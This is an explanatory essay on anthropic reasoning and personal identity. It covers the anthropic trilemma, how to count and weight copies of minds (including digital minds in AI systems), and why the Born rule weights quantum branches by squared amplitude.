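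The mistake is easier to see when the stakes are higher. Suppose a hundred copies of you sit in separate cells, and a guard warns one of them that he will be shot tomorrow. He can take a drug that makes him forget the warning. If he takes it, he can reasonably believe there is only a 1% chance that he is the one, because he no longer remembers what the guard told him. But the drug doesn't protect him, and the guard shoots him the next day.

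Some people on LessWrong nevertheless accept that amnesia can make a person more real. In their view, you exist in every world that fits your memories. If you forget whether a dog crossed your yard yesterday, then worlds with the dog and worlds without it both fit, so you exist in more worlds and have more reality fluid. But forgetting doesn't change the worlds or the people in them. It only enlarges the set of people who count as "you", and it isn't clear what anyone gains from that. Those people mostly made decisions in the same way already, so forgetting the dog doesn't give them any more influence. The gain also disappears if you care a little less about yourself after each loss of memory.

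*Re: QTI & euthanasia*, an older message to the Everything list, a mailing list for people who think all possible worlds exist, expresses doubt that such questions have answers. It compares them to asking how likely you are, from your own point of view, to throw a six when you know you will forget having thrown the die. To predict a future experience, you have to be able to link it to what you know now, and amnesia prevents this.

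### What "expect" could mean

The contradiction in the lottery case depends on treating two questions as one. Before the draw, you want to know what will happen to you. During the ten seconds, a copy that hasn't looked at its screen yet wants to know where it is. The answers can differ, as we can see if the coin-and-copies case includes a person who is awake before the toss and goes to sleep expecting to wake up in one of the rooms.

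If her experience continues in exactly one copy, she has a 1/2 chance of waking as H and a 1/4 chance each of waking as T1 or T2, so she should expect tails with probability 1/2. A copy that has woken up can still follow SIA and assign tails a probability of 2/3, because it may not be the copy in which her experience continued. Similarly, a child picked at random is more likely to come from a large family than a small one, but this gives the child no reason to expect to have many children.

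If she instead continues in every copy, she has a 1/2 chance of becoming two people, which is different from a 2/3 chance of becoming one of them. Here too, extra copies don't make an outcome more likely in advance, so the lottery trick doesn't work.

We can also support Bostrom's answer by reading "I expect to be a winner" to mean that most of my selves at that time will be winners. This gives 99.9% at five seconds and one in a billion at fifteen, without breaking any law of probability. To apply the chain rule at fifteen seconds, we need the share of *fifteen-second* selves who were winners at five seconds, which is one in a billion. The earlier calculation used the share of *five-second* selves who were winners, which is 99.9%. The two shares are equal in ordinary life because each earlier self leads to one later self, but here a trillion earlier selves lead to one.

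Each reading is consistent, so we need some other reason to choose between them. If experience continues in only one of two identical copies, something has to determine which, and it is hard to say what that could be. Both copies remember being her, and neither would notice any difference if her experience had continued in the other. The share of future selves is well defined, but it is less clear why anyone should feel hope or fear in proportion to it, especially if it will reverse in ten seconds.

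The problem can arise without any merging. Imagine a society that allows everyone 99 copies but reserves a person's property for the original. One machine makes the copies one at a time, always from the original, and tells each copy its number. Each time, you seem to have a 1/2 chance of still being the original, which comes to less than one in 10^29 over 99 rounds. A second machine makes all 99 copies at once, which seems to give you a 1/100 chance. Yet both machines leave one original and 99 copies. If the second machine actually makes the copies one after another, taking three milliseconds for each, it is unclear which calculation applies.

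Stuart Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) mentions one LessWrong user's answer, that anticipation is not a fundamental feature of the world and we shouldn't expect it to work outside everyday life. On this view, asking whether you will win is like asking whether a virus is alive. We can describe the virus completely and still argue about the word, and once we know that one branch in a billion ends with a winner, there is nothing left to find out. This may be correct, but it is less comforting than the comparison suggests, because almost everyone's plans depend on what they expect to happen to them and few people's depend on whether viruses are alive.

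### Is merging a kind of death?

One could object that merging a trillion people into one kills all but one of them. A winner should then expect a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the merge. Before the draw, you should expect a 99.9% chance of winning and then ceasing to exist. If you still exist after fifteen seconds, your chance of being a winner is one in a billion. This view preserves the chain rule and lets copies add weight without giving anyone psychic powers.

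It also makes the trick terrifying, because you would give yourself a 99.9% chance of dying within seconds by arranging for something to happen in a branch your friends will almost certainly not see. It is also unclear who dies, because the merged program still has every memory and plan that any of the copies had. If losing a few seconds as a separate individual counts as death, the winners who only forget a number may be dying too, and so may the rest of us whenever we forget something.

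The objection also doesn't apply if the winner skips the merge. She could spend the prize on computers to keep the trillion copies running in step permanently, in which case nobody would die and the 99.9% would never change.

### Chocolate bars in place of expectations

Armstrong replaces questions about what he expects with questions about what he would choose, such as whether he would give up a chocolate bar now so that a copy could have two later. For convenience, he assumes that two bars are always exactly twice as good as one. His lottery ticket has odds of a million to one, but the figures below use Yudkowsky's billion to one.

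In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Stuart Armstrong starts from his intuitions. He uses SIA for probabilities. When he plans ahead, he averages over his future copies, because he thinks a hundred copies enjoying the same thing are no better than one. Once he is one of the copies, he looks after himself, unless the computer is about to delete him, in which case he cares about whoever will be left.

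These reasonable-sounding intuitions conflict. Before the draw, Armstrong wouldn't give up one bar to get two bars in the winning branch, because he values those two at only two billionths of a bar. During the ten seconds, a copy that hasn't seen the result is 99.9% sure it has won, so it would make the same trade. Armstrong would therefore give up some chocolate beforehand to stop his copies from trading. Someone could keep taking his chocolate by selling him this ban and then selling his copies a way round it. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Armstrong concludes that his intuitions are wrong.

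A reader thought Armstrong was being too hard on himself. Suppose you know you will have a breakdown for an hour, during which you'll wrongly believe you are about to die. In that state you would refuse to give up one bar now for five later, so it makes sense to pay somebody today to accept the deal for you. You disagree with your later self only because it knows less, and your loss is limited. But the comparison isn't exact, because the belief in the breakdown case is false, whereas the copy's confidence in winning is what SIA recommends, and the copy hasn't forgotten anything the earlier Armstrong knew about the ticket.

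*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II* replaces the intuitions with four assumptions:

- The number of copies has no value in itself.
- Preferences don't reverse, so he would never pay now to change what a copy will choose later, or the other way round.
- In purely selfish matters, such as whether to have chocolate now or later, copies choose as he would.
- No copy is special in itself.

Armstrong argues that, if we use SIA's probabilities, only one way of valuing copies fits all four. The copies must share a single set of values. Benefits to the wider world count once however many copies there are, but personal benefits add up across copies.

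To see why they add up, suppose ten extra copies will appear in ten minutes and vanish ten minutes after that. You can have one bar now or two in ten minutes, and the extra copies get nothing. If you averaged over all eleven people, the two bars would come to only 2/11 of a bar per person, and you would take the one bar now. But the presence of ten bystanders shouldn't change what you choose for yourself, so averaging must be wrong.

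A reader pointed out that adding has odd results too. If every copy gets two bars, the total is 22, so you should prefer this to three bars for yourself after the copies are gone. You should even be willing to pay to create identical copies who eat some chocolate and disappear. The reader would rather have two bars than one bar and a million short-lived duplicates eating one each. Armstrong accepts that this is counterintuitive, but he sees the assumptions as an ideal that people might approximate and that one would want an AI to follow.

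*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III* applies the new rule to the lottery. Before the draw, Armstrong would now give up one bar in exchange for two bars to *every* copy if he wins, since that payout is worth 2,000 bars on average. He still wouldn't give up a bar for two bars to one copy, or to the merged winner. The copies still make the bet during the ten seconds, but the earlier Armstrong now agrees with them, so the money pump is gone.

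He can describe these choices in at least three ways. With SIA and a separate decision for each copy, he comes to believe that he has probably won. With SSA, he thinks he has probably lost, but cares more about chocolate in the branch with more copies. Or he can keep the ordinary odds of one in a billion and treat his choice as deciding for all the copies at once. He prefers the last description as the most elegant, but says that no experiment could distinguish the three. That is a good result for anyone who only wants to know what to do, but it leaves open what the ticket buyer should expect to see, because her expectation changes in the first description and stays the same in the other two.

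### Leaving anticipation out

Wei Dai thinks this gap may not matter. In the first comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he suggests that anticipation and the sense of continuity evolved and will start to mislead us once minds can copy and merge. He prefers UDT, a decision theory he proposed, which chooses a policy for all copies together and uses neither anticipation nor self-locating credences.

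He argues that there is a correct anticipation if and only if there is a correct self-locating credence. Suppose a forgetful driver can't tell which of two intersections he is at. Right after he decides whether to turn, he sees a sign that identifies the intersection, but he will forget it before the next one. The probability he gives to seeing a particular intersection's sign must equal his credence that he is at that intersection, so if there is no correct credence, there is no correct anticipation either.

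Dai had made a related point on the Everything list, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. In his example, a different digit has come up in each of ten universes. The universe with a 0 contains 91 copies of him, and each of the other nine contains one. All the copies must give the same answer when asked whether the digit is 0, and a correct answer provides money for his survivors. If he counts copies, he should be 91% confident in 0 and answer yes. Dai would answer no, because this supports his survivors in nine universes instead of one. His choice makes sense because there is one payment per universe. If every copy collected a separate prize, answering yes would win 91 prizes and answering no only nine.

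Anticipation can also conflict with good planning. Suppose you are about to split into copies A and B, and A will have a button. If A presses it, A will be tortured; otherwise, B will be tortured for longer. Before the split, you would want A to press it. Afterwards, A expects to feel the pain only if it presses the button, so it probably won't. Someone who decided without relying on anticipation, and cared equally about both copies, would press it.

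But most of what people want involves anticipation, and Dai sees no obvious way to translate those wants into UDT. He asked whether someone facing torture should make extra copies first, and said we can't answer it with UDT until we decide how much to care about each copy. One idea is to settle unclear cases by asking which preferences evolution would favour, but that depends on which part of reality you look at, since strange preferences could thrive in strange worlds. Dai would therefore need a natural measure over all of reality, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

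A reader objected that giving up the thread of experience would be much like dying. Dai admitted that he might not want to give it up either. He suggested making a copy that uses UDT, giving it most of your resources, and living an ordinary life under its protection. When someone asked about the puzzle again twelve years later, he said he wasn't aware of any significant progress and had mostly stopped working on it.

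## What counts as another copy

The lottery trick needs a trillion copies of the winner, and people who argue about it mostly assume we know how to count them. Yudkowsky's question about a mind on three processors shows why counting them is hard. Engineers sometimes run the same program on three machines in step, so that two can outvote one that fails. If the program is a mind, we could count physical instances and get three, or count distinct computations and get one. We could also measure the amount of hardware, and then three light processors might count for less than one heavy one.

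The choice of what to count can change the answer in the coin-and-copies case. Suppose the laboratory runs H on a machine with three redundant processors, and T1 and T2 on one processor each. If we count processors under SIA, heads has three copies and tails has two, so the probability of tails drops from 2/3 to 2/5. If we count distinct computations, the probability is 1/2, because T1 and T2 are the same computation.

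### Does a duplicate add an experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one. He calls the view that there are two *Duplication* and the view that there is only one *Unification*. He is counting experiences rather than people, since one person could perhaps have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people could share one.

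He defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so concern about suffering gives them no reason not to make it. The universe may be infinite, in which case random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure.

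On the Everything list in 2008, Bruno called this wishful thinking. He thought ethics survives in such a universe because some histories are more common than others. He is right that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true, but his alternative needs some measure of how common a history is, which seems to bring back the counting of repeats. Bostrom also treats the implications for ethics and evidence as relevant, because he thinks they partly determine what Duplication means.

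His argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. In a universe that contains every possible human experience, someone measures the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 K even if its true temperature is 2.7 K. Our reading of 2.7 K is still good evidence, because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. On Unification, though, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, and there are presumably as many distinct experiences of reading 3.1 K as of reading 2.7 K. The correct reading would then be no more common than the mistaken one, so we couldn't learn the temperature by measuring it.

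Unification also makes your experience depend on distant strangers. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred in another galaxy.

Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains, piece by piece, between opposite ends of an operating table. You never seem to jump across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

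### The case for counting identical runs once

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2017), is more sympathetic to the idea that repeats add little. He imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are dying at 21 with their brains intact. We can scan them and let them live on as programs in sealed computers, each with a rich simulated world. Kent asks whether we should run N different people once each or run Alice's life N times. Repeating Alice's life takes fewer resources because it needs only one scan. Her runs are identical down to the random numbers, and she never learns of the others.

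If each life has value V, running Alice N times and running N different people are both worth N × V, so we should pick whichever takes fewer resources. Kent describes two intuitions against this. *Replication futility* is the intuition that running Alice N times is no better than running her once. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker intuition that running her N times is worse than running N different people. He finds the weaker one hard to escape. If someone promised him an extra year of life as a program, he would feel little gratitude for a further promise to run the same year again elsewhere.

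A person could accept Duplication and still believe in replication futility. Perhaps a billion Alices have a billion experiences, but only the first adds any value. Bostrom's argument about pain assumes that the second pain is as bad as the first, so it can't refute this view. But Kent's example uses happy lives, and it is much easier to be indifferent to the billionth happy Alice than to the billionth Alice in agony.

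The repeats may not even be separate experiences. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing shouldn't matter. That number can even be hard to determine, since we could regard one circuit as several parallel circuits by mentally dividing each wire lengthwise. The LessWrong post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* gives a cruder version, in which a computer made of dominoes runs a conscious program and every domino is cut in half. The left halves and the right halves now each run the program, but it is odd to think that cutting the dominoes has created a second mind. It is also odd to think that someone running the program by hand on paper could double the experience by drawing every pencil stroke twice or using a thicker pencil.

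But people who ignore exact duplicates will find it hard to count near-duplicates in full. Suppose two of Alice's lives are identical, except that once or twice in one of them a dot in her visual field is briefly the wrong shade. Kent argues this difference can't turn a worthless repeat into a full extra life, so near-duplicates must also add very little. We then need a measure of how similar two lives are, and a rule for how value falls as they become more alike. He doubts people will agree on either. The same rule might discount one worker ant because it is so like another, and in a large enough population it might discount some humans too.

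### Splitting a chip

Suppose a chip runs a conscious program along with its whole simulated world. An engineer then does the following, where the last three steps come from Bostrom:

1. She replaces every flat wire, and every other component, with one twice as thick.
2. She imagines a plane running lengthwise through all of them. No current crosses it.
3. She inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
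4. She moves the two halves far apart and turns up the power, so that each half gets as much current as the whole chip had.

Here is how much there is at each stage, relative to the original chip:

| Stage | Physical instances | Distinct computations | Mass of hardware | Energy used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thicker components | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Imaginary plane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
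| Insulation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Separation and more power | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone can agree that imagining a plane through the wires doesn't create a second mind. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when insulation is added along that plane. Before that, if something blocked the top half of a wire, current would flow through the bottom half instead. Afterwards it couldn't, and the two halves could process different inputs independently. Colin Klein's account of computation, which is based on what each part is disposed to do, implies that the change happens at the same step, because the halves have no separate dispositions until the insulation divides them.

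Nothing blocks the wires and the inputs never differ, so the same currents flow in the same places before and after the engineer inserts the sheet. If Bostrom is right, the engineer creates a mind by blocking a current that wasn't going to flow.

The other answers are just as hard to accept. If we count distinct computations, there is only one, even when the halves are in different galaxies, until a stray signal makes a dot flicker in one of them, and then there are two. If we measure mass, the thicker wires doubled the experience, although they made no difference to the program, and shrinking chips makes the minds running on them less real. If we measure energy, the engineer doubles the experience by turning up the power.

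### Fractions of a mind

The engineer could also add the insulation gradually, for example one component at a time. A duplicated logic gate is far too simple to have an experience, so at first no experience is duplicated. Once the separate stretches of circuit are large enough that each would support some experience on its own, parts of the original experience exist twice. Bostrom finds this unproblematic, because each part is either duplicated or not.

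In the other version, she inserts a leaky sheet everywhere at once. At any moment, each point in the sheet lets a signal through with probability P. If P is high and the leaks change often, the halves will normally keep affecting each other and act as one computer. But by a huge coincidence, every point might block its signals for the whole run. It is unclear whether this counts as two runs of the program or as one run that happened to look like two. If a computation has to be reliable to count, and reliability comes in degrees, then perhaps duplication also comes in degrees.

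Bostrom thinks we have to face this even with a single computer. Imagine one with unreliable parts that happens to complete a run correctly. There are three ways this could happen:

- The parts sometimes break down, but none of them did. The computer really ran the program.
- Some parts broke down and gave the right outputs by luck. The computer only mimicked the program.
- The parts have no reliable core. Each gate is just disposed to give the right output with, say, 99% probability, and every gate happened to do so.

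The third case is the difficult one, though with a billion gate operations the chance of a perfect run is less than one in 10 to the power of four million. We can imagine a series of computers whose gates range from perfectly reliable to completely random. The first computer runs the program and the last doesn't, but it seems implausible that a tiny change in reliability somewhere in between would switch a whole mind on or off. Nor can we say that part of the experience is missing, since every part has the same claim to exist. So Bostrom suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly as reliability does, and that a computer in the middle of the series might support 0.85 of a mind.

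On this view, a mind wouldn't notice a drop in its quantity of experience, because 0.3 units of a pain feel exactly like one unit. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has it instead of two. Bostrom uses this against a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a man's neurons with silicon one at a time. Chalmers argues that the man's experience can't fade, because he would have to fail to notice bright red turning to dull pink. Bostrom replies that the quantity of experience could fall without changing how it feels, so the man would have nothing to notice.

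One could reject the fractions and say it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer ran the program. Bostrom answers that fractions could usefully refine a concept that is too blunt for such cases. His assumption that a smooth change in hardware must produce a smooth change in experience is weaker. Water heats up smoothly and then boils, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out a similarly abrupt change.

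### When does anything run a program?

To count runs of a program, we need to know what it takes for a physical system to run it. A simple answer is that a system runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states and it passes through them in the right order. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock in the sun warms up and is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its states during the first and third minutes "A" and its states during the second and fourth minutes "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, so by the simple test it has run the program. With enough labels, we could match the rock to the program for a human mind. If matching labels were enough to run a program, every rock would run every mind and there would be no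 point in counting copies.

In his 1996 paper *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers replied that the match has to cover what the system *would* do as well as what it did. If the program would have gone through different states from a different starting point, the rock would have to do the same, and labels assigned afterwards don't ensure that. He also required each part of the program's state, such as the contents of a memory cell, to correspond to its own part of the hardware, with the right causal links between the parts. He added this condition because a clock with a dial could meet the first one for simple programs that take no input.

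This seems to deal with the rock, but it doesn't tell us how many times a thick chip runs its program. For that we need a rule for when two parts of a system are independent enough to count separately, which Bostrom's insulation is meant to provide. Both answers also make experience depend on things that never happen. That may be fine for deciding whether a pocket calculator can add, since we want to know what it would do if we pressed other keys, but it is stranger to think that whether a system feels pain depends on what it would have done with inputs it never received.

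### The heavy brain and the triple brain

*We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (mako yass, 2021) contains an example that raises most of these disagreements. You know that you are one of two artificial brains, but not which. They face different futures and have to prepare differently, and each cares only about itself. One is an old, heavy model. The other is made up of three redundant brains that run in step and control one body. The heavy brain has twice the mass of those three combined. How likely is it that you are the heavy one?

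- If each physical brain counts once, the probability is 1/4.
- If mass is what counts, it is 2/3.
- If each brain counts for the physical force or votes it commands, it is 1/2.
- If only the pattern of computation counts, it is also 1/2.

In the post, mako yass favours something like mass or energy, without much confidence. He rejects force because having equal power in the world tells you nothing about which brain you are. He rejects pattern because nature doesn't merge repeated computations, as a programmer with limited hardware might. When a reader asked how anyone could know this, he agreed that the argument didn't conclusively refute pattern. He also raises a version of Bostrom's worry about evidence. If rare experiences count as much as common ones, we should expect very strange lives, and most of us don't have them.

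Another reader compared the puzzle to the situation of a child whose father will drive him in a car with either three passenger seats or one. If the child knows nothing about how his father chooses, he should give each car a probability of 1/2, regardless of the number of seats. But the child will occupy only one seat, whereas every brain in the puzzle is occupied. The comparison works only if we already know that three brains running in step don't hold three observers.

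Readers also proposed measuring the energy used for computation, which would at least exclude bones and casings. But atoms in any warm object constantly exchange energy, so we would need to know which exchanges belong to the computation, which is Putnam's problem again. One reader instead proposed measuring how much information a brain processes per second, but later gave up the idea after hearing the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argue that the number of copies isn't definable in general. Kosoy would ask only how likely it is that the computation behind your experience is running anywhere.

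The post treats the weight for expectation and the weight for compassion as basically the same. If that is right, building a heaven for brains with almost no weight would be a terrible waste. But the post's main support is that its author's compassion seems to work this way, and Kent's intuitions about Alice suggest that other people's may not.

### Twice the copies or twice the amplitude

Quantum mechanics provides another argument against ignoring duplicates. In the forum thread *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, a reader compares ways of running an uploaded mind. Doubling the size of its transistors seems to add nothing, but doubling its quantum amplitude should be four times as good, because the Born rule squares amplitudes to get probabilities. Yet both changes increase something that underlies the mind's experience while leaving the experience itself the same.

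Anyone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation has to give some weight to amplitude. Otherwise a one-in-a-million disaster would be as bad as a nearly certain one, since both happen in some branch. All the branches exist, just as all the copies do, so anyone who says that amplitude counts because it is a probability, while the number of copies is not, still has to explain why amplitude should behave like a probability.

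*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* makes the conflict more precise. Suppose twelve computers are running the same mind. Plan A gives a reward worth x to eight of them, and plan B gives it to six. If duplicates don't count, the plans are equally good, as long as all the rewarded computers stay identical to one another. The post adapts an argument by the physicist David Deutsch to show that plan A is better:

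- By symmetry, rewarding one of two equal groups is worth x/2. This is plan B.
- With three equal groups, you should also take the average, so rewarding two of them is worth 2x/3.
- Now follow plan A with a fair bet, in which four of the eight rewarded computers gain y and the other four lose y. A fair bet is worth nothing, so it shouldn't change the value of the plan.
- After the bet there are three groups of four, which get x + y, x − y and nothing. The average is 2x/3, so plan A was worth 2x/3 all along.

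Someone who ignores duplicates can consistently object that the bet turns two distinct experiences into three. But Deutsch's argument uses the same step to explain why the Born rule should guide decisions, and it would be strange to accept the step for quantum branches and reject it for computers. The post doesn't claim to prove the two views inconsistent, since someone might find another explanation of the Born rule.

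Ignoring duplicates causes a further problem when combined with many-worlds. One reader imagined filling a computer's memory with random bits from a quantum source and running whatever program resulted. If many-worlds is right, every program that fits on the computer then runs in some branch. Someone who ignores duplicates must conclude that creating a happy or miserable program makes no difference, because it already exists. This is Bostrom's argument about an infinite universe, applied to a single computer. The post's author had thought many-worlds alone didn't lead to this result, but changed their mind.

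### Counting minds in AI systems

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, make it hard to tell what counts as one mind even without exact duplicates. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, points out that the clusters of chips that run these models often interweave the calculations for many chats. If each calculation would produce consciousness when run alone, it isn't obvious how many minds there are when they run mixed together. Bostrom's test suggests that they are separate if changing one user's message would leave the other replies unchanged, but someone who counts pieces of hardware might see only one system.

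*Where is the Mind?* (2026) separates the question of whether a single mind can extend across conversations and across chips in distant data centres from the question of whether a mind lasts for a whole conversation. It leaves open the possibility that one model hosts several minds, even of different kinds. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more sceptical about the whole enterprise. If someone says that an AI fears being shut down, the paper asks what "it" is, given that operators can run replicas, restore saved versions and move the program to new hardware.

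Lawyers need an answer so that they can decide which AI agent is responsible for what. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, three processors running in step would presumably be one agent. This is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't tell us how many of the processors could suffer. The paper also lists difficulties such as swarms of agents, systems from different companies that work together, and the ease of making copies.

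Forecasters face the same problem. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) considered whether to include an assumption about how to tell one digital mind from another. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) contrasts counting individuals with counting the basic operations that all relevant systems perform. Counting operations avoids the question of identity, but the total still has to be interpreted, because the same number could come from a million short lives or one long one, and from new thoughts or redundant checks of old ones.

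Better evidence about the systems might help with some of this. But *How to Count AIs* notes that researchers understand little of what goes on inside these models, so they have to infer an agent's psychology from its behaviour. Behaviour can't settle the case of the split chip, because the chip gives the same outputs before and after the insulation goes in.

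## Quantum branches: a case where physics supplies the weights

There is no agreed way to count the copies of a program, let alone to weight them. Quantum mechanics looks more promising. On the popular many-worlds interpretation, people split into several versions of themselves, and the theory assigns each version a number that physicists have used successfully for a century.

### Amplitudes, branches and the Born rule

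Quantum theory assigns a number called an *amplitude* to each possible result of a measurement. For example, measuring a particle's spin along a chosen direction gives either "up" or "down", and before the measurement the particle has an amplitude for each. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so the amplitudes for two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out. Physicists call this *interference*.

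Suppose a particle has an amplitude of √(2/3), or about 0.82, for up and √(1/3), or about 0.58, for down. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude, so up has a probability of 2/3 and down 1/3. This is the Born rule, which Max Born introduced in 1926. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, call it the main connection between the theory's mathematics and its experimental results. Experimenters have confirmed the rule's predictions many times, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

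In the textbook account, a measurement has one result. In the 1950s, Hugh Everett proposed that all the results happen, a view now called the many-worlds interpretation. The amplitudes keep evolving according to the theory's basic equation, and the experimenter becomes part of the same combination, with an amplitude of 0.82 for "up, and she sees up" and 0.58 for "down, and she sees down".

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, explain why neither version of her notices the other. The result leaves many traces in the surroundings. Once these traces differ enough, the two parts effectively stop interfering, and each evolves as if the other weren't there. We can then call them separate *branches*. This process, *decoherence*, takes less than 10^-20 seconds in a realistic room-temperature apparatus.

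Nothing in this account is random, and both results occur. It is therefore unclear what the 2/3 is a probability *of*.

### Counting the branches

The obvious approach is to count. There is one branch with up and one with down, so each gets 1/2.

Experiments rule this out. Suppose the experimenter measures 900 particles, all with these amplitudes. Every possible sequence of ups and downs occurs on some branch, and the great majority contain close to 450 ups, so someone who counts branches should expect about 450. The Born rule predicts about 600, give or take about 14, and laboratories get results like this. If branch counting were the right way to form expectations under many-worlds, experiments would already have refuted the interpretation.

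Counting branches also gives strange results in principle. In an example from Sebens and Carroll, an experimenter measures a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down, but hasn't looked at her detector yet. A colleague then measures another particle, but only if hers came out up. There are now two branches with up and one with down, so if she counts branches, she has to lower her credence in down from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nothing has happened to her, her particle or her detector. In real situations there isn't even a definite number of branches, because decoherence is gradual and how finely we divide the result is partly up to us.

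### Why the squares are conserved

We can picture the particle's state as an arrow of length 1, with up and down as perpendicular directions. The amplitudes are how far the arrow extends in each direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up to 1. Under the basic equation, the arrow turns without changing length.

If the up branch, with its squared amplitude of 2/3, splits into two equal parts, each part has an amplitude of √(1/3). The squares still add up to 2/3, but the amplitudes now add up to 1.15 instead of 0.82. Squaring the amplitudes therefore gives a total weight that stays the same however often a branch splits. If branches recombine, their amplitudes may reinforce each other for one result and cancel for another, but the total of the squares doesn't change.

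This is why the lottery trick fails if the winner splits into quantum branches. The winning branch starts with a weight of one in a billion. Splitting it into a trillion equal parts gives each part one in 10^21, which still adds up to one in a billion, and recombining them leaves the same total. (Nobody inside a branch could carry out the recombination anyway.)

Copying a program doesn't divide anything in this way. Suppose the laboratory in the coin-and-copies case replaces the coin with a quantum measurement that has equal amplitudes for heads and tails. The tails branch then has a weight of 1/2, and T1 and T2 are both in it. We could split that weight between them, giving each 1/4, or give each the full 1/2. The Born rule gives the weight of the branch but doesn't settle which is right.

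### The Ebborians

Yudkowsky's story *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008) shows how odd the Born rule would look to someone who met it without the rest of quantum theory. Its characters, the Ebborians, are aliens with brains like sheets of paper. When they reproduce by splitting, the brain divides down its thickness into two thinner sheets that can each think separately. An Ebborian stays conscious throughout, and for a short time the electric charges in each half still affect those in the other, so it is hard to say when one mind becomes two.

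One Ebborian, Yu'el, imagines splitting into 500,000 brains that wake in green rooms and three much thicker ones that wake in red rooms. He would expect to see green. But if the green brains then fuse into one, and the red brains do too, he seems to have steered himself towards the green future. *The Anthropic Trilemma* uses the same trick with a lottery more than a year later.

Another Ebborian, De'da, says he cares what happens to his future selves but sees no sense in asking which one he will be. Yu'el can't easily give up the question, because a theory on which brains form at random and have every possible experience would predict his present experience with certainty. To prefer ordinary science to that theory, he needs some way to say that chaotic experiences are rare or count for little.

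A third Ebborian then points out that their whole planet is splitting along a fourth dimension, often unevenly. The chance of finding oneself on one side is proportional to the *square* of that side's thickness, and nobody in the audience can explain why.

MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Where Experience Confuses Physicists*, summarises the sequel, in which the Ebborians propose many mysterious answers and one non-mysterious one, that a side cracks and falls apart when it gets too thin. The hope is that counting the surviving worlds equally would then still give the squared weights. But a reader of the first story asked why, if all worlds are equally likely, we don't live in one with almost maximum disorder, since the number of branches grows enormously as disorder increases. The reader thought, but wasn't sure, that removing the cracked worlds wouldn't solve this problem.

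The Ebborians' rule is harder to justify than ours. Suppose their planet splits into sides with 9/10 and 1/10 of the thickness. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so the chance of being on the thin side is about 1.2%. If the thick side then splits in half, its two parts have squares of about 0.20 each, and applying the rule to all three sides doubles the chance of being on the thin one, to about 2.4%. This can't happen with quantum branches, because splitting a branch into two equal parts divides its amplitude by √2 instead of 2. Yudkowsky meant the fourth dimension only as an analogy, but the analogy makes squaring look more arbitrary than it is.

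Conservation still doesn't explain why anyone should weight their expectations or choices by the squared amplitudes. There are two well-known arguments for doing so, one based on rational choice and the other on self-locating credence.

### The argument from rational choice

David Deutsch proposed in 1999 asking how a rational person would bet if she knew that many-worlds was true. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned Deutsch's idea into a detailed proof. Even if every result will happen, someone who accepts a bet has to weigh the gain to her future selves in some branches against the loss to those in others. Wallace thinks she has the same reason to care about each of these selves as anyone has to care about a single future self, because they are connected to her in the same way.

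In outline, the argument for our unequal split goes like this:

1. Start with an equal split. One bet pays a prize on up and the other pays it on down. After paying, someone erases every record of the spin. Both bets then lead to the same physical situation, with the prize in one branch and no prize in another of equal amplitude. A rational person should be indifferent between them, so up and down must have equal weight.
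2. The same reasoning applies to three branches of equal amplitude, so each gets 1/3.
3. Now take the particle with squared amplitudes of 2/3 and 1/3, and a bet that pays on up. In the up branch, someone measures another particle that has equal amplitudes, and nobody cares about the result. There are now three equal branches, and two of them get the prize.
4. By step 2, the branches with the prize have a total weight of 2/3. The extra measurement made no difference to anything she cares about, so up must have had a weight of 2/3 all along.

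Finer divisions deal with other fractions.

Wallace's full proof needs ten assumptions. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), in a version that covers this proof, sorts them into four about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality, and four specific to many-worlds. It argues that Wallace has proved only that these assumptions imply the Born rule, not the rule itself. Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, found some formal problems in the proof and suggested corrections.

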